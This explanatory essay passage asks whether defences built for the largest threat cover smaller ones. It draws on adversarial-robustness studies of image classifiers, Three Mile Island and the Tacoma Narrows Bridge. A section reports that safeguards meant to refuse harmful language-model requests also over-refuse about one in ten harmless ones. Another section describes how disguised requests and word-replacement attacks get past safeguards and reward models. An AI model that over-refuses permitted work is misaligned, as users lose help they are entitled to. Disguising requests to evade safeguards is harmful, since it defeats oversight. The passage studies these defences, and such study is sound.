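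A Euclidean guarantee has the opposite weakness. A guarantee of 0.5 covers a change of up to 0.5 to a single value, but it covers equal changes to all 3,072 values only if each is at most about 0.009. Croce and Hein (2019) show in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* that, for an image with d values, neither set of changes contains the other when the Euclidean limit is between the maximum-change limit and √d times that limit. Limits of 0.5 and 8/255 meet this condition, since 0.5 lies between 0.031 and 1.74. The Euclidean limit of 0.5 is the usual choice, according to *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021).

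Two guarantees together can sometimes cover a third kind of change. Croce and Hein also measure a change by adding up |δᵢ| over all the values. Suppose a classifier withstands every change that totals at most 12 and every change of at most 8/255 per value. The first guarantee covers a change of 0.5 to a single value. By Croce and Hein's formula, the two together cover all Euclidean changes up to about 0.22, which is more than 0.031 but less than 0.5.

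Withstanding the pair protects against more if the classifier is linear, meaning that a flat boundary separates its labels. If two points lie on the same side of a flat boundary, so does every point between them. A linear classifier that withstands two changes therefore also withstands any mixture of them, and the mixtures include every Euclidean change up to about 0.6. A common type of neural network consists of many linear pieces, though it is not linear as a whole. Croce and Hein train such networks to have larger pieces around the training images, so that the argument can apply there.

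### Abilities and harm

Containment depends on what attackers can do, not on how much harm they do. Security against someone who reads a vote does not establish security against someone who reverses it, whichever does more harm. Changing one value in a picture by 0.04 is a tiny alteration, but it falls outside a guarantee that covers much larger ones.

A defence that stops a large theft may not stop a smaller one by the same thieves. If a bank inspects only transfers above 1 million, a gang that would be caught forging a transfer of 10 million can still forge one of 10,000.

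## Attacks of a different kind: evidence from machine-learning models

Most image classifiers have no proof that they withstand any change to a picture, so researchers attack them and count how many pictures they still label correctly.

### Training a model on attacks

The most common defence is *adversarial training*, which means training the model on pictures that an attack has already altered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the version on which much later work builds. It treats each training picture as follows:

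1. Start from a random change within a fixed limit, such as 8/255 per value.
2. Calculate how the model's error would respond to a small increase in each value of the picture. These rates together are called the *gradient*.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the error, and trim any change that goes over the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the model so that its error on the altered picture is smaller, and go on to the next picture.

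In symbols, the training looks for the model settings θ that minimise the average, over pictures x with correct labels y, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where L is the error and S is the set of permitted changes. Steps 1 to 4 search for the maximum and step 5 lowers it.

This is a coverage argument. If the model makes only a small error on the worst change in S, its error on every other change in S is no larger. But the search may miss the worst change, because the error has many separate peaks and the search climbs only one of them.

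To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches found many changes that were far apart, but nearly all raised the error by about the same amount. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would find a much worse change. If so, a model that resists this search would resist all gradient attacks.

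Their tests supported the conjecture. They used two standard collections of pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). The trained CIFAR10 model labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly and 45.8 per cent under the strongest attack. Its accuracy was 46.8 per cent under a gradient attack that used a different measure of error, and 56.1 per cent under an attack that took only one step. Attackers who could not see inside the model worked out their changes on another one and did even less damage. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.8 per cent without an attack and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack.

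Training on the strong attack mattered. When Mądry and colleagues instead trained models on the one-step attack with a large limit, the models learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to the full search.

The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, and the training covered only changes that stayed within a fixed limit for each value. Mądry and colleagues also reported that their MNIST model kept good accuracy against changes with a Euclidean size of up to 4.5, which are large enough to confuse a person. This apparent protection against a different kind of attack was probably an illusion.

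Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a model in the same way and explained its behaviour. Most values in a picture of a digit are 0, and the model had learned to ignore values below a threshold. An attacker who can add at most 0.3 to each value mostly stays below that threshold. A Euclidean attacker can exceed it by concentrating the change in a few values, but following the gradient does not reveal this, because small steps below the threshold have no effect on the error. Attacks that use no gradients, and instead try altered pictures to see which label the model returns, easily fooled it. When Tramèr and Boneh included these attacks, the model labelled only 11.3 per cent of digits correctly at a Euclidean limit of 2.

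This does not refute the conjecture, which was about gradient attacks, but a tester who used only the strongest gradient attack would have thought the model was safe.

### Kinds of change the training left out

Tramèr and Boneh also trained CIFAR10 models against one kind of change and tested them on another. Some attacks had a limit on the maximum change per value, some had a limit on the *total change* (the sum of |δᵢ| over all values), and others slightly rotated and shifted the whole picture. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model still labelled correctly when the attacker could use whichever of two kinds of change worked on that photograph.

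| Model trained against | Maximum or total change | Maximum change or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum change only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other kind only | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Both kinds | 61.1 | 65.7 |

The model trained against maximum change scored 71.0 per cent when the attacker used only that kind of change, but 16.4 per cent when the attacker could also use total change. The model trained against total change did much better against the kind it had not been trained on, scoring 53.4 per cent against maximum change. Training against total change therefore gave a good deal of protection against maximum change, but the reverse was not true. This direction could not have been predicted from the limits alone, because neither set of changes contains the other.

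Better training might close some of these gaps, but Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no training can. Suppose a classifier must sort items into classes A and B using one strong clue and 10,000 faint ones. The strong clue is usually +1 for A and −1 for B. Each faint clue averages +0.03 for A and −0.03 for B, with a standard deviation of 1. A single faint clue is therefore almost useless, but their sum points to the right class more than 99 per cent of the time.

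One attacker can change every clue by 0.06, which can make the faint clues of an A item look like those of a B item but hardly affects the strong clue. Another attacker can make changes that total 2, enough to turn the strong clue from −1 to +1 but not to change the sum of the faint ones much.

Now the classifier receives an item whose strong clue points to A and whose faint clues point to B. It could be an A item altered by the first attacker or a B item altered by the second, and the classifier has no way to tell which. If it answers A, the second attacker succeeds, and if it answers B, the first does. No classifier can therefore average better than 50% accuracy across the two attackers. One that relies on the strong clue resists the first attacker but loses to the second.

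Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for maximum change and rotations. They warn that their synthetic data are much simpler than photographs, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied attacks that the defender had not anticipated. They trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack, using photographs in 100 categories. Some of the attacks warped the picture or covered parts of it with artificial snow or fog. A score of 100 on an attack means a model does as well as the best models trained against that attack. The last column below averages the scores on six kinds of attack that none of the models in the table was trained against.

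| Limit per value in training (out of 255) | Unaltered pictures labelled correctly (%) | Score against maximum change | Score against six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training against maximum-change attacks tripled the model's score on the other six kinds of attack. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 then improved the score against maximum-change attacks but lowered it against all the others. Most researchers measured only the score against maximum-change attacks, and a developer who did the same would have concluded that the model was getting safer.

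The choice of training attack also mattered. Training against Euclidean changes raised the average score on the six other kinds of attack to 50.7, with gains on every kind except fog. Still, models trained against one of these attacks usually scored above 80 on it, and often above 90.

In a later version of the paper with the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested models on eight attacks, most of them new. A standard model trained against maximum change labelled 38.9 per cent of pictures correctly under that attack and 10.0 per cent, on average, under the eight others. The same model without adversarial training scored 1.6 per cent on the eight, so the training helped. But a larger, newer model with no adversarial training scored 0.0 per cent against maximum change and 19.2 per cent against the eight. Resistance to maximum change was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for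 resisting the other attacks.

### Training against several kinds together

Tramèr and Boneh tried to close these gaps by training models against several kinds of attack, using either every altered version of a picture or only the version that raised the error most. Both methods beat training on one kind. But the best CIFAR10 model scored 61.1 per cent against maximum and total change, while models trained against only one of these scored 71.0 and 66.2 per cent against their own kind. On MNIST, a model trained against maximum, Euclidean and total change together labelled only about half the digits correctly under attack, partly because training had again made its weaknesses hard for gradient searches to find.

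Using the specialised models side by side does not solve the problem. The system still has to choose which model's output to use, and Tramèr and Boneh point out that a combination of two models, each resistant to one kind of change, may resist neither kind.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved the search for damaging changes. At each step, their method finds the most damaging move for each kind of change and keeps the worst, so the search can switch between kinds. Against changes of up to 0.03 (maximum), 0.5 (Euclidean) and 12 (total), their CIFAR10 model classified 47.0 per cent of photographs correctly, compared with 40.6 per cent for earlier methods. On MNIST, with limits of 0.3, 2 and 10, the score rose from 42.1 to 58.4 per cent. These are useful gains, but the CIFAR10 model still failed on more than half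 the photographs.

The evidence is mixed on whether joint training helps against kinds of attack left out of the training. Kang and colleagues found that training against maximum and Euclidean changes together took twice as much computing as Euclidean training alone and raised the score on the six other kinds only from 50.7 to 50.9. Kaufmann and colleagues reported a larger gain with the Meta Noise Generator, a method that learns what changes to train on. It reached 51.1 per cent against unforeseen attacks on CIFAR10, compared with 21.4 per cent for the best result from training on one kind. But elsewhere they report 41 to 46 per cent for training on one kind, so the true gain may be modest.

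More recent work confirms that the conflict is hard to remove. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) compared methods on photographs in 100 categories, using maximum change and an attack that shifts the colours of the whole picture. One earlier method scored 25.5 per cent against maximum change, as high as a model trained on that attack alone, but only 2.9 per cent against colour shifts. The Meta Noise Generator scored 4.7 per cent against maximum change and 30.3 per cent against colour shifts. Under simplifying assumptions, Xie and colleagues explain the conflict by arguing that a model trained to ignore colour has to rely more heavily on other features, so small changes to those features do more damage.

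The paper's own method first predicts which kind of attack was used on a picture, then sends the picture to a part of the model trained for that kind. It can tell the attacks apart because changes to individual values show up as fine-grained noise and colour shifts as broad patterns. The method scored 13.6 per cent against maximum change and 37.4 per cent against colour shifts. That is the best balance of the three, but specialised training provides almost twice as much protection against maximum change. The method also learns its categories from known attacks, so it might well send a picture altered by a new kind of attack to the wrong part of the model.

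The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes trade-offs between kinds of resistance as inherent and says that an existing way of balancing them requires a lot of computation when there are many attacks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews new training objectives, larger models and combinations of models. It says that all three have brought limited gains and that the last two require too much computation for practical use. Both papers propose their own methods, which is a reason to stress the faults of rival ones, but the numbers that Xie and colleagues report are consistent with their criticisms.

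### Safeguards on language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem. They train safeguards to block harmful requests, and some people disguise their requests to get past them. Developers cannot train on every disguise, so it matters whether training on some of them protects against the rest.

The strongest support for the coverage argument comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which proposes a safeguard that adjusts part of a model's inner workings. The researchers trained it separately on plainly worded harmful requests, requests disguised by people, and requests disguised by computer, and also on all three together. They measured how often it refused attacks and how often it mistakenly refused harmless requests.

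| Trained on | Attacks refused, average (%) | Benign requests let through (%) | Over-refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Disguises written by people only | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| Disguises generated by computer only | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| All three | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

Training on a single kind of attack worked about as well as training on all three. The safeguard trained only on plain requests still refused more than 96 per cent of attacks on average, so here training on even the simplest threat seems to have protected against harder ones. Training on all three made little difference to false refusals, which rose slightly on one measure and fell slightly on the other.

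This is very different from the results on pictures. A likely reason is that all the disguises hide the same sort of harmful request, so a safeguard that responds to the request can work without recognising the disguise. In pictures, a rotation and a colour shift have little in common that a classifier could learn to recognise.

If that is right, the protection may not extend to other subjects. A safeguard trained to recognise requests about weapons in any wording might miss a plainly worded request for help with fraud, because the harmful subject is different. The experiment compares training on different disguises, so it does not settle this. The safeguard's designers also ran the test themselves. The last column of the table matters to users because a safeguard that wrongly refuses about one in ten harmless test requests may be irritating enough that a developer loosens it.

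Training a language model to resist one kind of attack can also fail to protect it against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that score texts, including the *reward models* that grade a language model's answers during its training. Some attacks on these models replace words in a text, and others insert new content. Training against one kind did not reliably protect against the other, in either direction. The failure of training against replaced words is more worrying because it applied to methods that the paper calls the current standard for language models.

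As a partial exception, reward models trained against inserted content also became more resistant to replaced words, and this training helped more than one of the standard methods did. Protection carried over better in this direction than in the other, as with total and maximum change in pictures.

### Why a test needs many attacks

An attacker can choose his method, so a defence should be judged against his best choice. Tramèr and Boneh therefore let the attacker pick the most effective kind of change for each picture. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly under each of two attacks. An attacker who can use either one succeeds on ten pictures if both attacks work on the same ten, but on twenty if they work on different pictures. You can't tell from the separate scores which is the case.

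Adding an attack to such a test can only lower the defence's score or leave it unchanged. The result from one strong attack is therefore an upper limit on how well the defence does against the whole set. That limit may be far above the actual score, as it was for the CIFAR10 model whose score fell from 71.0 to 16.4 per cent when the attacker gained a second option.

Averages hide the same problem. Two of the methods that Xie and colleagues compared average 14.2 and 17.5 per cent over the two kinds of attack, but score only 2.9 and 4.7 per cent on the kind they handle worse. A language model with an average refusal rate of 96.44 per cent could likewise fail often against one disguise. Even if every disguise worked just 3.56 per cent of the time and attempts were independent, about half of all users who tried twenty times would get through.

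The worst result over a list of single attacks may still be too favourable, because attackers can combine them. Tramèr and Boneh mixed a partial rotation with a partial change to the pixel values, keeping the combined effort within the original limits. This lowered the score of the CIFAR10 model trained against both kinds of attack from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent, and that of the corresponding MNIST model from 83.8 to 62.6. Mixing maximum and total change lowered the score less, from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent, roughly as expected if the model is close to linear around each picture. Premise 3, about threats in combination, was therefore nearly true for maximum and total change but clearly false for rotation combined with changes to pixel values.

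### Coverage within one kind

Defenders can reply that a defence against one kind of attack is worth having even if it does not stop the others, and the evidence supports them. When Mądry and colleagues tested their models on changes smaller than those used in training, accuracy was at least as good at every size. They did not have to train a separate model for each size or each way of searching for changes. In tests on text-scoring models, stronger training against replaced words brought consistent gains against several ways of choosing the words.

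This saves a lot of work, since each additional kind of attack adds to the training required. It also makes attacks harder for anyone who knows only the methods the defence covers. On MNIST, though, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the attack size used in training, so a developer needs to know where the protection ends.

Testing only small attacks can wrongly suggest that training against one kind of attack protects against another. Kang and colleagues trained a model against Euclidean changes and tested it on warped pictures. It appeared to resist slight warping well but failed when they warped the pictures more. Their earlier paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), recommends testing each kind of attack over a wide range of sizes for this reason.

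## Smaller accidents that take a different course

Containment does not support premise 2 for accidents. A burglar can leave his drill at home, but a large pipe that bursts cannot also drip like a small one. For accidents, the premise therefore needs its other support, that the defence works at least as well on smaller cases as on large ones. Planners might expect the coverage argument to do better with accidents than with attacks, because nobody designs an accident to get past a defence, but the argument still needs that support.

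Let s be the size of an accident, h(s) the harm it does despite the defence, and L the accepted limit on harm. Suppose engineers have calculated that h(S) ≤ L, where S is the size of the largest accident. If harm never falls as size increases, then h(s) ≤ h(S) ≤ L for every smaller accident, and the defence covers them all. If harm can fall as size increases, the engineers know only that accidents of size S stay within the limit, and a smaller accident of any size may exceed it. A smouldering sofa, for example, can fill a room with toxic smoke without giving off enough heat to set off the sprinkler.

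### The worst case in each group

Reactor safety engineers rely on this kind of reasoning, but only within groups of similar accidents. The IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) recommends a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. List the events that could start an accident anywhere in the plant, including operators' mistakes, whether the reactor is running or shut down.
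2. Group the events that threaten the plant in a similar way and need similar systems to make it safe again.
3. Sort the groups by how often such events happen, so that the same limits apply to everything in a category.
4. For each safety limit, calculate the *bounding case*, the event that comes closest to breaching it.
5. Confirm that this case really is at least as bad as the others it stands for.

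Feedwater is the water that boils into steam for the turbine and so carries heat away from the reactor. The IAEA's "loss of main feedwater" group includes the loss of one feedwater pump, the loss of all of them, and a break in a feedwater pipe at a place that valves can close off. Losing every pump is at least as bad as losing one, and the plant needs the same systems either way, so the argument that guarding against the worst case covers the others is convincing here.

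The bounding case need not be an accident anyone expects. Analysts may combine several events, or exaggerate the consequences of one, so that a single calculation covers the whole group.

Step 4 usually produces more than one bounding case, because a plant has several limits. According to the IAEA, analysts should examine several effects of a loss of cooling water, including those on the fuel, the pressure inside the containment (the strong building around the reactor) and the release of radioactive material. The table gives made-up results for three leaks in a reactor.

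| Leak | Highest fuel temperature (limit 1,200°C) | Rise in containment pressure (limit 4 bar) | Radioactivity released outside (limit 10 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pipe breaks | 1,000 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Medium pipe breaks | 1,100 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Thin tube in a steam generator breaks | 400 | 0 | 12 |

A break in the largest pipe fills the containment with the most steam, so it is the bounding case for pressure. The medium break is the bounding case for fuel temperature. In a real reactor, a smaller break can heat the fuel more because water escapes more slowly, so the pressure inside the reactor stays high for longer and the largest emergency pumps cannot push water in against it. The thin tube loses the least water, but it separates the reactor's water from the steam that goes to the turbine, so its leak can bypass the containment. It is the only leak that breaches a limit, so an analyst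 who had calculated only the largest break would have found the reactor within all three limits.

None of these three leaks is worse than the other two in every respect, and the IAEA's procedure does not require one to be. It uses a separate bounding case for each limit and calls for special attention to accidents that bypass the containment, because even a fairly small release can then be severe.

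Analysts once hoped to avoid such complications by giving every quantity in the calculation a pessimistic value. The IAEA no longer suggests this for new analyses unless scientific knowledge is limited, because it can hide important effects and the pessimistic values can cancel each other out. For example, assuming a low flow from the emergency pumps is pessimistic for the temperature of the fuel but optimistic for the steel vessel around it, which can crack if too much cold water hits it while it is hot and under pressure.

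"Smaller" can also mislead when it refers to the state of the reactor. A reactor that is shut down produces much less heat than one at full power. But the IAEA points out that during a shutdown the crew may have disabled automatic systems, drained some of the cooling water, switched off instruments or opened the containment. Less of the defence may therefore be in place to remove the heat that remains.

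The accepted limit may also be stricter for smaller accidents. Reactor fuel sits in *fuel rods*, long metal tubes whose walls keep the radioactive material in. The NRC (2025), the American nuclear regulator, described a petition to limit ruptures to 1 per cent of the rods after a small break and 10 per cent after a large one. This is reasonable if small breaks are more common, but a plant could then fail the limit for small breaks even though they do less damage. If 8 per cent of its rods would rupture after a large break and 4 per cent after a small one, it would meet only the limit for large breaks.

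### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was running at 97 per cent of full power when its feedwater pumps stopped. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the report of the President's Commission that investigated the accident, puts the time at 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. The safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds. This was an ordinary loss of feedwater, and the plant had automatic responses for it.

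Less heat was leaving the reactor, so the pressure of its cooling water rose. As designed, a relief valve opened at the top of the *pressurizer*, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the pressure steady. The valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Radioactive water and steam escaped through it, turning the loss of feedwater into a *loss-of-coolant accident*, which belongs to a different group.

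The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, found that the operators believed the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve actually closed. High-pressure pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators then saw the water level in the pressurizer rise. They had been trained to keep it within set bounds, and they feared that the system would fill with water, leaving no steam to cushion changes of pressure, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

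The leak went on for more than two hours. As the water boiled away, the top of the reactor core was uncovered and the fuel overheated. The tube walls of about 90 per cent of the fuel rods failed, and parts of the core may have been hotter than 4,000°F (about 2,200°C). The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost at least $1 billion. It also concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the pumps.

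### Why the small leak was harder to handle

Licensing reviews had concentrated on sudden breaks in very large pipes. The Kemeny Commission found an attitude that if engineers could control such breaks, they did not need to analyse "less important" accidents.

When a large pipe breaks, pressure collapses and the reactor loses much of its water within seconds. Nobody could diagnose the problem and start the right pumps in time, so designers made the response automatic. The crew also has little chance to interfere, because all the instruments indicate the same large leak and the most urgent cooling is done before anyone could decide to stop it.

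A small leak develops slowly, and at Three Mile Island the readings were misleading. The operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the system contained. That level would have dropped if a pipe lower down had broken, but the open valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The level rose while the reactor was losing water, so the operators applied a sensible rule for an overfull system to one that was running out of water.

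The control room made this harder to notice. The Kemeny Commission found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off scale, and the alarm printer fell far behind and then jammed. The written procedure for a valve stuck open did not mention that water would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve behind it.

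The extra time that should have made this slow accident easier to handle also let the operators switch off equipment that was working. Although the small leak required less water and a slower response than the large break, the operators had to diagnose it correctly from confusing evidence, and nothing in the plans for the large break provided for that.

### The hydrogen

The fuel rod walls contained zirconium, a metal that reacts with steam at very high temperatures and gives off hydrogen. While seeking the plant's licence, the owners told the NRC that hydrogen in the containment would not be significant for weeks after a large break, and the NRC agreed.

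At Three Mile Island, the much smaller leak produced a dangerous amount of hydrogen within ten hours. The hydrogen burned or exploded inside the containment, raising the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch, or almost 2 bar. The Kemeny Commission estimated that 44 to 63 per cent of the zirconium had reacted, producing 1,000 to 1,300 pounds of hydrogen. In its view, the NRC's emphasis on large breaks "did not cover the effects observed in a smaller accident".

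Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer and a member of the Commission, rejected that inference. He pointed out in his *Supplemental View* that an analysis of a break of any size will predict a great deal of hydrogen if it assumes that emergency cooling falls as low as it did in the accident, so small leaks have no special tendency to make hydrogen.

He is right about the chemistry. Analysts had earlier forecast little hydrogen because they assumed that the pumps would keep the fuel cool. That assumption was much safer for a large break than for a small one, since a large break gives the crew neither the time nor an apparent reason to turn the pumps down. An analyst who applied the forecast to small leaks would have applied the same assumption to them.

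### Whether the argument was at fault

Pigford also maintained that engineers had known about, analysed and predicted accidents of this type. Other plants had come close to one. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The incident did no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

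Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core and damaged fuel. According to the Kemeny Commission, an NRC official had warned of such an operator error in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed a warning on to the companies that ran the plants.

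Estimates of the probabilities were also available. WASH-1400, a large government study of reactor risks, had found that small breaks were much more likely than the large ones in the licensing analyses and could have the same consequences. By then, American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected in that time. The NRC had not systematically used the study in its reviews.

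Failure to act was therefore a large part of the explanation. One clear instruction to leave the pumps running until the crew understood the leak might have saved the reactor. The attitude the Kemeny Commission described is harder to establish. Pigford objected that the commission had not examined attitudes directly and could draw valid conclusions only from what people did. The warnings would probably have moved faster through the manufacturer and the NRC if both had taken small leaks more seriously, but nobody can show this.

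Even if someone had acted on every warning, the coverage argument would still have failed, because the engineers found the danger by studying a small leak separately. Pigford agreed that small breaks needed more analysis and planning. He blamed safety analyses that ignored how poorly trained the operators were and what their bad procedures could lead to if the valve stuck open. Blaming the omission of people is a better diagnosis than blaming the size of the pipe, but it also explains why pipe size mattered, since leaving out the operators makes little difference to the first minute of a large break and a great deal of difference to two hours of a small leak.

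The accident also provides some evidence for the coverage argument, because the containment held. The Kemeny Commission reported that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while the reactor's cooling circuit alone retained 7.5 million. Pigford added that earlier official studies had assumed far more damage to the core, and a far larger release into the containment, than occurred. He cited staff calculations that the building would have survived even a meltdown. A thick building works whether or not anyone diagnoses the accident correctly, so preparing it for the worst case also covered this smaller one, much as a wall built for the largest flood holds back smaller floods.

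The plant's defences kept the public's exposure to radiation low, but the owners still lost a reactor. Whether the defences covered the accident depends on which limit is accepted.

### What the rules required

Since 1974, American rules had required plant owners to calculate how the emergency cooling would perform for pipe breaks of many sizes, from small ones up to a complete break of the largest pipe. In these calculations, the fuel rods' walls had to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and the hydrogen they gave off could not exceed 1 per cent of the amount that would form if all the metal in them reacted.

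These calculations were strict about broken equipment. Pigford explained that an applicant had to assume three failures at once: a component failure that starts the accident, the loss of either the plant's own power or its outside supply, and the failure of whichever single active component would make the accident worst. These failures did not include a crew turning down working pumps because of a misleading gauge reading. A valve stuck open was not a broken pipe either, and it gave the opposite pressurizer reading from a break lower down, so owners could calculate many break sizes and still miss the accident that happened.

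After 1979, the NRC made owners reanalyse small breaks and use the results to rewrite their emergency procedures and retrain operators. Plants had to install a reliable indicator of whether the relief valve was open, and an instrument that showed how close the cooling water was to boiling. Under the new symptom-based procedures, operators checked whether the core was getting enough cooling, and restored it if not, without first having to work out which accident they had. This can help even in an accident nobody has listed, as long as the instruments show the right symptom. The NRC also tightened its requirements on hydrogen.

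Regulators have since been looking for ways to give the largest break less weight. In *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), the NRC proposed voluntary alternative rules for analysing emergency cooling that would take account of how likely different breaks are. *Proposed Guidance for Evaluating LOCAs Encourages Early Adopters of New Approaches* (2025), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described draft guidance that would let NRC staff treat breaks at certain locations as *beyond design basis*, meaning outside the set of accidents the plant must be designed to withstand under the strictest rules.

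A much broader proposal followed in July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would use numerical thresholds drawn from data to decide which events belong in that set. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, it would also remove detailed references to loss-of-coolant analyses from the rule on what a licence application must contain, partly to suit reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The NRC's chairman hoped the commissioners would have a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

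Paying more attention to likely accidents fits the lesson of WASH-1400, but there are two reasons for caution. First, equipment sized for the largest break provides spare capacity in smaller ones, and owners who no longer have to plan for the largest break may buy less capacity. Second, probabilities do not show how an operator will interpret a misleading gauge. WASH-1400 had reported that small breaks were likely, but an engineer had to think through the events at Davis-Besse to see that a crew might turn off the pumps.

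### A bridge in a moderate wind

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had made it strong enough to resist the steady sideways push of a much faster wind. That push grows with the square of the wind's speed, so a wind of 80 miles an hour pushes four times as hard as one of 40. The designers therefore had good reason to think a moderate wind was safe.

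The bridge fell because its deck twisted, not because the wind pushed it sideways. The deck was unusually narrow, shallow and flexible, and that morning it began to twist. Each twist changed the flow of air over the deck in a way that drove the next twist further, an effect engineers call *flutter*. The wind put more energy into the motion than the structure could absorb, until the cables that held up the deck began to snap.

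A steady wind at the design speed would probably have destroyed the bridge too, because flutter generally persists once the wind is fast enough to start it. The bridge was therefore never safe from the largest threat. The designers had calculated how hard such a wind would push on the bridge but left out the motion it could cause. The mistake showed first in a moderate wind because moderate winds are more common.

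The bridge's earlier behaviour is a better example of a smaller threat doing more harm. In the months before the collapse, the deck often rolled up and down in light winds. Wind flowing past a blunt object leaves a trail of whirls, which form more often as the wind speeds up. The deck bounces most when the whirls form at the rate at which it naturally moves up and down, so a somewhat faster wind can make it bounce less. A test only at the highest expected wind speed would miss this. Designers of long bridges now test models in wind tunnels over a range of speeds.

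## Attackers who turn to what the defence leaves open

An attacker can look for the method or target that a defence leaves open, unlike wind, which reaches the speed at which a bridge is weakest only by chance. Blocking the largest threat may therefore change how often the smaller ones occur.

### A model of switching

Suppose a gang can steal from a bank in two ways. It can break into the vault, which works 50% of the time and brings in 100, or rob a cash van, which works 40% of the time and brings in 20. The bank loses whatever the gang gains. The gang multiplies each chance of success by the gain and picks the vault. The bank then fits a better door, which cuts the chance of breaking in to 5%.

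| Method | Chance of success | Gain | Expected gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault, old door | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Vault, new door | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Van | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |

The gang now robs vans. The bank's expected loss per attempt has fallen from 50 to 8, a great improvement but smaller than the drop to 5 we would expect if we considered only the door.

If p is the gang's chance of getting into the vault, the bank loses the larger of 100p and 8 per attempt. A better door reduces losses only until p falls to 0.08, so the bank wasted whatever it spent on lowering p from 0.08 to 0.05. It can now reduce its losses only by protecting the vans. If guards halve the gang's chance of robbing a van, a van is worth 4 to the gang, so it goes back to the vault, which is worth 5.

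The total also depends on the number of attempts. If the gang robs ten vans instead of trying the vault once, the bank loses 80, more than it lost before it bought the door. But a gang that cared only about money and could always have robbed ten vans with the same effort would have done so from the start, so the increase in attempts needs an explanation. Other gangs may copy the method, or the large attack may have offered something besides money. A terrorist group, for example, may want the attention that one spectacular attack brings. It might turn to ten smaller attacks, with more victims in all, only when it can no longer manage the spectacular one.

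Before the bank fitted the new door, its records contained no van robberies. An insurer using those records would have put the expected loss from van robberies at zero, although two in five attempts would have succeeded. The museum insurer's frequencies would be misleading in the same way once the director had improved the locks. A planner who is about to block the largest attack therefore has to estimate how well each remaining method would work if somebody tried it.

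Some defences leave the attacker nothing to switch to. If the bank had marked its banknotes so that nobody would accept stolen ones, robbing a van would have been as pointless as breaking into the vault.

### A punishment too drastic for small attacks

*Deterrence* makes the attacker expect a punishment that outweighs his gain, whereas a vault door makes his attack likely to fail. A punishment terrible enough to deter the largest attack may not deter smaller ones, even though they offer less to gain, because the attacker also considers how likely the defender is to inflict it.

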